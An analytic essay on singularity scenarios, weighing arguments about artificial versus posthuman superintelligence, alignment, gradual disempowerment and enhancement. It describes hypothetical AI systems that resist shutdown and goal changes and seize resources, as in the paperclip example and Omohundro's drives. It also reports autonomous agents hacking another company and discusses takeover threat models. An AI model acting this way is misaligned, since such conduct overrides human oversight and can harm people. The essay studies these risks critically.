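# Dystopian and Utopian Singularity Scenarios, and the Race Between Artificial and Posthuman Superintelligence

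## What is a technological singularity, and what are its two main versions?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which accelerating technology produces superintelligence and people can no longer predict human affairs from past experience. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. People who expect a singularity tend to place it around the middle of the twenty-first century, but they disagree about which kind of mind will become superintelligent. In one version, engineers build or train an artificial superintelligence in software, without deriving it from any particular human. In the other, people reach posthuman superintelligence by enhancing, extending or copying human minds. Writers usually portray the artificial version as a catastrophe and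 the posthuman version as a triumph.

### From a remark to a theory

The word goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They discussed how the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers often print Ulam's sentence about the singularity as von Neumann's own, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, date the conversation or say which of them chose the word. The sentence describes change too fast for human life to continue in its present form, but does not mention thinking machines or improved humans.

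The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

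The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into three premises: humans will create human-level AI, that AI will create AI somewhat above the human level, and the improved AI will go on to create superintelligence. The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and most of the dispute concerns the second and third. Good did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long each step would take. If each generation of machines improved on the last by half as much as its predecessor had, the total gain would never reach twice the first improvement, and there would be no explosion.

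Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti defend a slowdown of roughly this kind in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a volume of essays and replies. In his reply, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue against them. If extra intelligence became steeply harder to get as brains improved, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, but it needed far less time. This is decent evidence against steep diminishing returns below the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it, where minds rather than natural selection would do the designing.

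The novelist Vernor Vinge brought together the word "singularity" and the argument for it. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He expected a break with the past because minds able to run such experiments much faster still would, he thought, differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.

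Vinge also distinguished the singularity from ordinary technical progress, which Good had not done. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence "the essence" of the singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He described two grades of superhuman intelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs very fast. A "strongly superhuman" mind thinks in ways that speed alone could not produce. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

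He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find means to improve the natural human intellect.

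Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, in contrast to AI. The term now covers any method of increasing human intelligence, from computer tools to implants and gene changes. Vinge thought IA was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on a working mind should be simpler than understanding one and then constructing it from scratch. He also thought IA was already under way without its developers noticing. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get a top score on any written intelligence test in existence. The text that popularized the word "singularity" therefore already included the idea that humans might themselves become the superintelligence.

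### Three marks of a singularity

By 2009 the term had so many meanings that the computer scientist Amnon Eden and several philosophers set out to check whether it had any stable meaning. In the opening chapter of the 2012 volume that resulted, Eden, Eric Steinhart, David Pearce and James Moor found the notions of acceleration and discontinuity in every account they examined.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. Authors disagree about which quantity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the best-known defence of the idea, counts the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson uses measures of economic growth. Others list milestones, such as the first vertebrates, mammals and humans, and point to the shrinking gaps between them. From such curves, as Eden and colleagues reconstruct it,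 advocates build an inductive argument:

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last at least several more decades.
3. If it does, it will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies radically.
4. So a disruptive transformation is likely, and Kurzweil puts it at about 2045.

This argument extrapolates a trend with little explanation of mechanism. Good's describes a mechanism and doesn't depend on a trend, so a reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

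Discontinuity means a turning point in history, whether it takes a few hours or a few decades. The term "singularity" draws more on the black hole than on the mathematical function that goes to infinity. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary that outside observers cannot see past and from which nothing returns. Kurzweil and others hold that superintelligent minds would create a similar barrier to prediction, since people could not follow their reasoning well enough to foresee what they would do.

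In 2012 the four authors counted a manuscript as dealing with a singularity hypothesis if and only if it dealt with both acceleration and discontinuity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, added superintelligence as a third characteristic. He illustrated it with IQ scores, which rank people against one another and would be meaningless for a mind orders of magnitude more capable than any person.

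Eden presents the addition of superintelligence as a clarification, explaining in a footnote that the earlier definition took it to be implied. But the addition changes which scenarios count as a singularity. The historian Henry Adams, who measured progress by the amount of coal society burned, calculated in the early 1900s that history was speeding towards a limit it would reach by about 2025. In 1970 Alvin and Heidi Toffler described an accelerating shift to a knowledge-based society and ranked it above the industrial revolution. The 2012 chapter includes both accounts in its history of the idea. Both involve acceleration and a break, but neither depends on minds better than ours. Read literally, the two earlier conditions would even allow an economic and ecological collapse at the end of a long boom, which Eden and colleagues mention as a rival forecast. Requiring superintelligence excludes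 all of these. It also excludes von Neumann's remark, if Vinge read it correctly, although Eden still cites that remark as the canonical statement of discontinuity.

The other two marks also exclude some cases. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that machines may surpass humans, but he sees no reason to think this step is more important than earlier rises in complexity, such as those that produced stars or life. Eden counts him as a critic because he rejects the discontinuity. Superintelligence that arrived gradually and left the future about as predictable as before would not be a singularity on this definition.

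Some critics deny that a singularity is coming. The physicist Theodore Modis argues in the 2012 volume that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains. Early on, such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15 per cent, growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling and can increase only about sevenfold more, which Modis thinks is too little for a singularity. Kurzweil replies that single technologies do level off, but that computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for over a century by passing from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Vinge's reply seems stronger. He argues that a singularity depends on whether computing and software reach the level that superhuman intelligence requires, and that a curve can flatten above that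 level as easily as below it. Two other chapters in the volume compare belief in the singularity to religion. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls the promise of blissful, immortal life as software "techno-supernaturalism" and argues that it closely parallels older doctrines of resurrection and heaven. She mainly criticises Kurzweil's posthuman future, and the resemblance to religion has little bearing on whether machines can design better machines. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello examine the premises of Good's argument, judge them less than probable, and conclude that believers are "fideists", people who believe without adequate evidence. They say explicitly that this does not make the singularity false. Part of their case, that no computer in 2012 could write even the simple programs set for beginning students, no longer applies because AI systems now routinely write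 software.

### Two versions under one name

Eden and colleagues organised their volume around the claim that the word "singularity" covers two very different scenarios. Part I presents the case that a singularity of artificial superintelligence is likely, and Part II covers what such machines would value and how to make them safe. Part III covers posthuman superintelligence, and Part IV presents sceptical views. Short rebuttals follow most of the chapters.

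Good's intelligence explosion drives the first scenario, as software improves software and each generation appears faster than the one before. In the second, people amplify their own abilities until they or their descendants no longer have the physical and mental limits that define the species. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, expect such posthumans to overcome ageing, disease and stupidity. The philosopher David Pearce, a co-author of the opening chapter, calls his version a "biointelligence explosion", in which humans rewrite their own biology and use the gains to rewrite it better. Good's argument applies fairly easily here too, because it requires only a mind, not necessarily a machine, that can design a more capable successor.

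Four routes to posthuman superintelligence recur in the literature:

- **Genes.** Parents or doctors would select or edit the DNA that influences intelligence, so that each generation starts with better brains.
- **Implants.** A brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, would connect a person's thinking directly to computers.
- **Uploading.** Engineers would scan a particular brain and run software that reproduces its working closely enough to think as that person does.
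- **Tools.** People would leave their brains alone and think better with the help of computers, networks and AI.

An upload could belong to either scenario, depending on whether one classifies minds by what they are made of or by what they descend from. It is software, and could be copied, sped up and edited like any other program, so Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing in Part I, treat brain emulation as one way of making AI. The editors put it in Part III, with the posthumans, because it begins as a copy of a person. Classifying by descent draws attention to the question most people care about, which is whether the minds that come after us will be in any sense ours. Classifying by material is more useful to someone who worries about how fast a mind can copy and improve itself.

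The labels for the two scenarios come from the 2016 report, in which Eden describes the machine singularity as "often dystopian" and the posthuman one as "usually utopian". These hedged phrases describe the stories people tell, not forecasts. He also says that machines threaten human existence only if people take no precautions. A few lines later he drops the hedges and writes that the term stands either for one of the greatest threats to humanity or for its most magnificent transcendence. He blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in public debate, and adds that the two outcomes may be in a race with each other.

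The hedged wording is more accurate because the literature he was summarising contains clear exceptions on both sides. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in machines could destroy everything people value, but that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Vinge thought IA was the easier route and had hoped to show that it was also safer, but admitted he could not.

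## Does machine superintelligence have to end badly?

Eden's view that machines threaten human existence only if people take no precautions is less reassuring than it sounds, because it leaves open whether anyone knows of precautions that would work. Writers who doubt it rarely imagine a machine that hates people or rebels against them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal.
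2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once someone has switched the machine off or changed its goal.
3. Nobody knows how to specify everything people value, or how to instil it reliably in a machine.
4. So a sufficiently powerful machine will probably pursue something other than human welfare, and will use up what people need in order to live.

### Harm without malice

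The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), illustrated the gap between capability and goals with a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers mean well but make a serious mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns the whole earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

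A superintelligence could understand what people value without valuing it too, just as a confidence trickster can understand what his victims want. Its intelligence would therefore not necessarily stop it from pursuing a goal that seems pointless to us, such as making paperclips. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would be better at ethics than we are, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but it could still lack the motivation to act on what it understood. This argument shows only that a dangerous goal is possible, not how likely one is.

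The paperclip machine makes more paperclips if it has more metal and energy, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and prevent a shutdown, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to have such drives. Eden points out that Omohundro assumed machines that improve themselves and try to maximise some measure of success, in conditions such as free-market competition. A machine that answers a question and then stops has much less to gain from seizing power.

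Giving the machine a better goal is hard. People disagree about morality, and Eden notes that even if they agreed, engineers could rarely guarantee that a complex program does what they specified. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate what we would want if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. Its answer might well be better than any list of values we could write. But this method works only if the machine already aims to do what we mean, which engineers would have to achieve some other way.

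Eden uses the human treatment of animals to show how much harm indifference can do. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. Hunters unintentionally drove the sea mink to extinction, and road builders destroy anthills without a thought. Eden expects superintelligent humans and machines alike to be more indifferent to us the further their intelligence exceeds ours. His examples show how a catastrophe could happen without ill will, but they are poor evidence that machines will be indifferent, since pigs, minks and ants had no part in designing us. Developers design AI systems, so the outcome depends heavily on how much control they have over those systems' goals.

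In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that today's developers don't choose the goals of their AI systems. Developers grow a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they understand little of what the numbers do. Training rewards behaviour, so it preserves whatever drives led to good behaviour during training, including drives that would produce quite different behaviour once the system has new options. Their main analogy is with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and so left us with a taste for sweet things. Chemists later made sucralose, which satisfies that taste but supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mature preferences of a superintelligence to be at least as hard to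 foresee, and expect a world that satisfies them to not include humans.

They also argue that engineers can practise on systems too weak to resist correction, but their methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to overpower everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. The two conclude that governments should halt the work worldwide.

There is good reason to think that training produces something other than exactly what developers intended, but the argument from there to human extinction is weaker. Developers can inspect a model, choose its training data, correct a bad habit and check whether the correction lasted, though imperfectly. Natural selection involved nothing like this. Human drives also haven't drifted as far from their origins as the sucralose example suggests, since most people still want food, company and children. Yudkowsky and Soares can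 answer that drives diverge from their original function as options widen, and that a superintelligence would have far more options than humans have. Neither analogy is decisive. Much depends on how many chances developers get to find and correct bad goals before a system becomes too capable for them to correct.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* gives a reason to expect many chances to avoid a bad outcome. It distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while techne has improved enormously and varies more from person to person. Machines would therefore overtake people over a long period, and human organisations could keep control of them. This makes a sudden takeover less likely, but a long transition has its own dangers.

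### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a power-seeking AI. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without humans. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on humans may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

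In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. Firms pay the workers they need, and those workers' spending gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff, or on human approval of every important decision, will lose out to firms that do not. Less of the money then reaches people who could spend it on human needs.

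Governments would also lose some of their reasons to look after citizens. A state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people more easily than one that lives on their taxes, and revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check. The state could tax AI profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

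Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of economic and political decisions. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate art and spread their traditions more widely, but whose cultures remain marginal in the surrounding states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop supplying goods that only humans use.

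The relative kind is much easier to believe. To reach the absolute kind, people would have to lose their property and political rights as well as their wages, since pensioners and shareholders already live without working. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments have seized property and revoked rights before, and stopped short of ruin only because they still needed people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give institutions time to adapt.

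A more hopeful reply is that people could use AI systems to spot their loss of influence and organise against it. This might work if the systems served their users' long-term interests. Alignment in the narrow sense of making each system do what its designers intend would not guarantee that, because a system can do exactly what its owner asks while competition pushes the owner to ask for less and less human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

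### What a good outcome would require

In their chapter of the 2012 volume, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accept most of the argument from indifference but still describe a very good outcome, a controlled intelligence explosion. Engineers would first work out how to build an AI with stable, desirable goals, and only then let it improve itself. A benevolent superintelligence could make discoveries much sooner than economic growth, which might eventually bring them too. Bostrom suggests it might end disease and poverty, halt ageing, and greatly increase people's intellectual and emotional capacities.

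Bostrom also explains why good goals at the start might be enough. A machine that cares about people would have no reason to turn itself into one that does not, because people would then be worse off. It would therefore stay benevolent through the same tendency to preserve its goals that makes the paperclip machine so hard to stop. But Muehlhauser and Salamon warned in 2012 that some designs, such as brain emulations and programs that evolve by trial and error, might have no clear place to write a goal. Today's neural networks have the same drawback, so in this respect a controlled intelligence explosion has since become harder to arrange.

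Bostrom worries that people could lose control of a superintelligence, and also that its creators might build it to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it. He thinks every human should get a significant share of the benefits, but that the exact division matters less than it seems, because the wealth would be so vast that even a tiny share could guarantee a very long and very good life.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doesn't think it would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of others.

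The estimate rests on how biology has advanced. Amodei thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, account for more than half of the progress. The same small group of researchers often makes them, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Amodei infers that better thinking could increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold. Within five to ten years of powerful AI, he expects or hopes for the following:

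- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95 per cent or more.
- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.
- Most mental illness becomes curable or preventable.
- Developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which Amodei calls a "dream scenario" and does not expect by default.

Amodei's numbers are based on past trends, but some go beyond what those trends support. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, he writes. A century at that rate would cut them by about 87 per cent, somewhat less than his figure of 95. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died, and he acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem. He writes that growth of 20 per cent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five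 to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, incomes would reach only about $5,000 after five years and roughly $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level when he wrote.

Amodei assumes that the AI is aligned, and remarks that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". This is fair, since he set out to describe what happens if everything goes right, but it means that his essay does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related complaint in Time's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (2025). She finds it odd to expect an AI brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways we never thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape our controls. An optimist can reply that an aligned AI could escape but would not try. But then the optimism depends on alignment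 succeeding, and the quality of the controls matters much less.

Amodei is less confident about politics than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and thinks it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that support it. The good outcome thus requires a few governments and companies to acquire overwhelming power and then share the benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, describes a similar prospect, a century's technological progress in a few years, with more concern. Societies would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and the dangers it lists include AI-enabled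 autocracy.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have solved alignment and learned to govern themselves well, and asks what they would do all day. Machines would do all the paid work, which is a shallow form of redundancy. In what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, they would also leave most unpaid effort without a practical purpose. A drug could replace exercise, a direct change to the brain could replace study, and a machine might be a better parent than a person. He thinks such lives could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, set themselves goals that rule out help from machines, as players do in a game, and keep up traditions that require human participants.

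### One person's utopia is another's dystopia

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and several are hard to classify as good or bad. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a single AI runs the world. It has ended poverty and disease, and people can choose among regions devoted to different ways of life, such as art, religion, learning or pleasure. The AI forbids them to harm one another or build a rival superintelligence, and enforces its rules by constant surveillance. Most people think this is a good arrangement. But they have no say in where their society is going, and some find their lives lack meaning because they have no important problems left to solve.

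Other scenarios in the book change how much power people have, or think they have. A "protector god" looks after humanity so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, which preserves their sense of control but leaves some preventable suffering in place. An "enslaved god" remains under human control, and its owners can use it to create abundance for everyone or to oppress everyone else. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, and they resent living like animals on display. The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator both have absolute power, but someone who judges a future only by how happy people are will rank them far apart. Someone who values self-government for its own sake may count both as dystopias.

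Bostrom uses the term "false utopia" for a different problem, a state of affairs that we might now judge desirable but in which we would have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Eden gives the example of a well-meaning AI that decides a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs would be best for us. A false utopia need not be so crude, and people might even vote for it beforehand. It is so dangerous because they could not undo it. A superintelligence that protects its goals will protect slightly wrong ones as firmly as right ones, so the stability Bostrom counted on to keep a benevolent machine benevolent could also make its mistakes permanent. It therefore matters whether people can still change their minds about an arrangement, even a pleasant one.

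### What current systems can tell us

Events in 2026 bear on these arguments, although none involved a superintelligence. That summer, autonomous AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in November, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that staff were asking whether some of the companies' internal models could ever be released safely.

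The hacking is evidence that agents can already do damage outside the company that built them. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because an agent may break into a computer as one step in a task, without any lasting aim. Such a break-in would still fit the argument from indifference, which predicts harm as a side effect. But people discovered this intrusion and could respond to it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system that could prevent any response. The conduct of weaker systems, good or bad, is an uncertain guide to how that one would behave. The doubts of employees with access to the strongest models also deserve some weight, though these are only their judgements of the risk.

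In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each new version speeds up work on the next. Writing code is only part of designing a better AI, and people still supervise the work. But this is an early form of the feedback that Good described, and the faster it runs, the less time developers have to find and correct bad goals. Amodei has said he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

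### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, AI leaders quarrelled publicly over who should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once statistics establish that self-driving cars are safer, and that the same reasoning applies to machines that are better at preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

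Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that efficiency would not justify either. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Castro observes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's, and the quarrel seems to be more about where automation should stop than about whether it should go ahead. All the participants have products to sell, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier.

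The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it will be difficult to maintain. In his own 2024 essay, Amodei writes that governments should not turn over their economic policy to an AI, but a few paragraphs later he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" raising growth in poor countries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments could lose power without ever deciding to hand it over. Officials and managers could delegate one task at a time, each for a good reason, until the people nominally in charge could no longer understand or reverse the machines' decisions.

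## Would superintelligent descendants of humans bring a good future?

People could avoid surrendering control to superintelligent machines by becoming superintelligent themselves. The main attraction of this posthuman singularity is that nobody would have to work out how to put human values into a machine, because the new minds would start with the values people already hold. Whether it would turn out well depends on which human traits survive the change and on what happens to people who do not change.

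### Life without disease or suffering

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions to transform body and mind. Genetics would let doctors reprogram existing biology. Nanotechnology would let them send microscopic robots through the bloodstream to repair tissue, destroy pathogens and connect neurons to computers. Robotics, by which he mainly means AI, would supply intelligence far beyond the human level. Eden and colleagues say the hope is to end ageing, disease and death, and Eden adds hunger.

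Kurzweil insists that this civilisation would still be human even once machines did most of its thinking, because he thinks the urge to exceed present limits defines our species. But our descendants could share that urge with us and little else. The medical benefits also don't favour posthuman superintelligence over artificial superintelligence, since Amodei expects an aligned AI to bring many of them to people who stay as they are.

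Vinge suggested that if people could have their most extravagant hopes, they should want humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. People who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Even in this best case, the unaltered people would only seem to be in charge, and their safety would depend on their successors choosing to keep treating them well.

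Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, hopes for an end to suffering in animals as well as people. He thinks that wealth and technology have done little for happiness because evolution left us on a "hedonic treadmill", a set of feedback mechanisms in the brain that pulls mood back towards a baseline after good or bad events. Evolution favoured jealousy and discontent over lifelong contentment because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Pearce would rewrite the genes that set the baseline, and keep raising it until the worst moments of a life surpassed today's best.

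Under Pearce's proposal, people's feelings would still vary with events, but between degrees of well-being, so that people still had preferences and learned from mistakes. Constant, uniform ecstasy would leave a mind unable to tell good news from bad. Pearce thinks almost any moral theory could accept this proposal, provided the theory does not require involuntary suffering. It is plausible that people could live this way, since some are already much more cheerful than others and function perfectly well. It is more doubtful that almost any moral theory could accept it. Parents who lost a child would feel only somewhat less blissful than usual, and many people would think that something had gone wrong with them.

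### Would full understanding make a mind kind?

People who abolished their own suffering might not care about anyone else's. Pearce acknowledges this, and remarks that Genghis Khan was not trying to spread universal bliss. His answer depends on what he counts as superintelligence. He thinks that IQ tests measure only formal reasoning. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would also understand other minds, explore unfamiliar kinds of consciousness and be able to tell what matters from what is trivial. His argument that such a mind must be benevolent runs roughly as follows:

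1. A mind that cannot grasp a basic feature of the world is not fully superintelligent.
2. The experiences of other creatures are features of the world, as objective as the mass of an electron.
3. To grasp an experience fully, a mind must represent it from the inside.
4. Any mind that represents agony from the inside feels that the agony ought to stop.
5. So a full-spectrum superintelligence would want to stop everyone's agony, and could not wantonly cause it.

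Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a similar pain when they see someone else get hurt. People pull a burning hand out of a fire without first proving that pain is bad. Pearce expects a mind that felt everyone's burns to react to each in much the same way.

Sociopaths look like a counterexample. Some score highly on IQ tests, and they know that their victims suffer but do not care. Pearce replies that they know this without being able to represent the experience, and that the rest of us have a milder form of the same defect. His reply works only if representing a pain brings a motive to stop it, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A person can remember last year's toothache in detail without any urge to call a dentist. Feeling someone else's distress may also make people want to get away from it. In experiments in the early 1980s,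 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues led students to believe they were watching a woman receive electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Students who felt mainly distress usually declined if they were free to leave, while those who felt concern for her usually helped. A superintelligence that could edit its own mind could escape the distress even more easily, by switching off its ability to represent the pain of others.

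Pearce could answer that someone who remembers a toothache calmly is not representing it fully, and that a mind that switched off its empathy would make itself more stupid. Both answers are consistent, but they make caring part of what he means by full understanding, so his conclusion holds almost by definition. It also leaves open whether a dangerous mind would need to be full-spectrum. A mind with no idea what pain is like could still design a virus or win a war. Pearce accepts something close to this for digital computers, which he believes cannot be conscious. He writes that a superintelligent program might fill the universe with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. A human whose enhancements improved only formal reasoning could be dangerous for a similar reason.

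The word "wantonly" rules out only pointless harm. Someone who feels the heat of a fire will still reach into it to save a child, and a mind that weighed all the experience in the world might hurt some creatures for the sake of others. It might also replace them painlessly. Pearce concedes that it is unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to keep walking the Earth in our present form. He suggests that it would perhaps rearrange a person's matter into a blissful and more intelligent being. He also says that classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness, seems to favour turning all accessible matter into whatever substance feels the most pleasure, which would end intelligent life. He thinks the question of how matter is best arranged remains very much open.

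Elsewhere, Pearce compares the disappearance of present-day humans to the way small children disappear by growing up. The comparison is reassuring only if today's people become the new beings, as children become adults. If a superintelligence replaced them with something happier, they would not have grown up. So even if every step of Pearce's argument holds, a mind that cares about whatever can feel may have no particular reason to keep humans.

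### Debugging a person

Eden and colleagues printed a reply to Pearce by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who doubts that people could safely reach the state Pearce describes. Reaching it depends on "biohackers" who edit their own genes and test each change in a computer simulation first. The reply does not address the argument about benevolence.

Nourbakhsh argues that a simulation would have to be as detailed as the real world to catch every side effect. He calls such a simulation the "Everything Engine" and sees no sign that steady progress in computing speed will produce it. Car makers test brakes more thoroughly than almost anything else, yet Toyota's engineers missed a fault in the Prius's brakes that appeared only under a rare combination of conditions, and a person is far more complicated than a Prius. He also recalls that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligent machines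 one layer of behaviour at a time. The second layer disturbed the first, and by the fourth there were more side effects than they could fix before the money ran out. He expects biohackers to spend much of their time undoing the results of earlier edits.

One of Pearce's own examples supports him. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then alters a second gene to dull the pain, and he admits that the number of things to consider would soon grow rapidly.

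This is a strong objection to self-experiment, because a person cannot go back to the last working version after a bad edit. It is much less relevant to whether the outcome Pearce wants would be good. Changing a few genes at a time, more slowly, would also avoid some of the difficulty. Nourbakhsh had a low opinion of AI and took IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as its best recent example. That opinion no longer applies, and better AI could well bring better simulations, but they would still need biological data that only slow experiments can supply.

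He makes a more troubling point almost as a joke. People might learn to control their moods long before they learned to improve their minds, and could then make themselves as happy as possible even if the new version was "mediocre and buggy". Unhappiness is one way people notice that something is wrong with their lives, so someone who removed it too early might never see a reason to fix the rest. Nourbakhsh also says that permanent happiness would turn into drudgery. This is less convincing, because Pearce proposes to remove the mechanism that makes people grow used to good things.

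### The first people to be enhanced

Enhancement would probably not reach everyone at once, and Vinge worried that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, though much of that deadliness may be unnecessary in a modern economy, where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much gentler than one based on "fang and talon".

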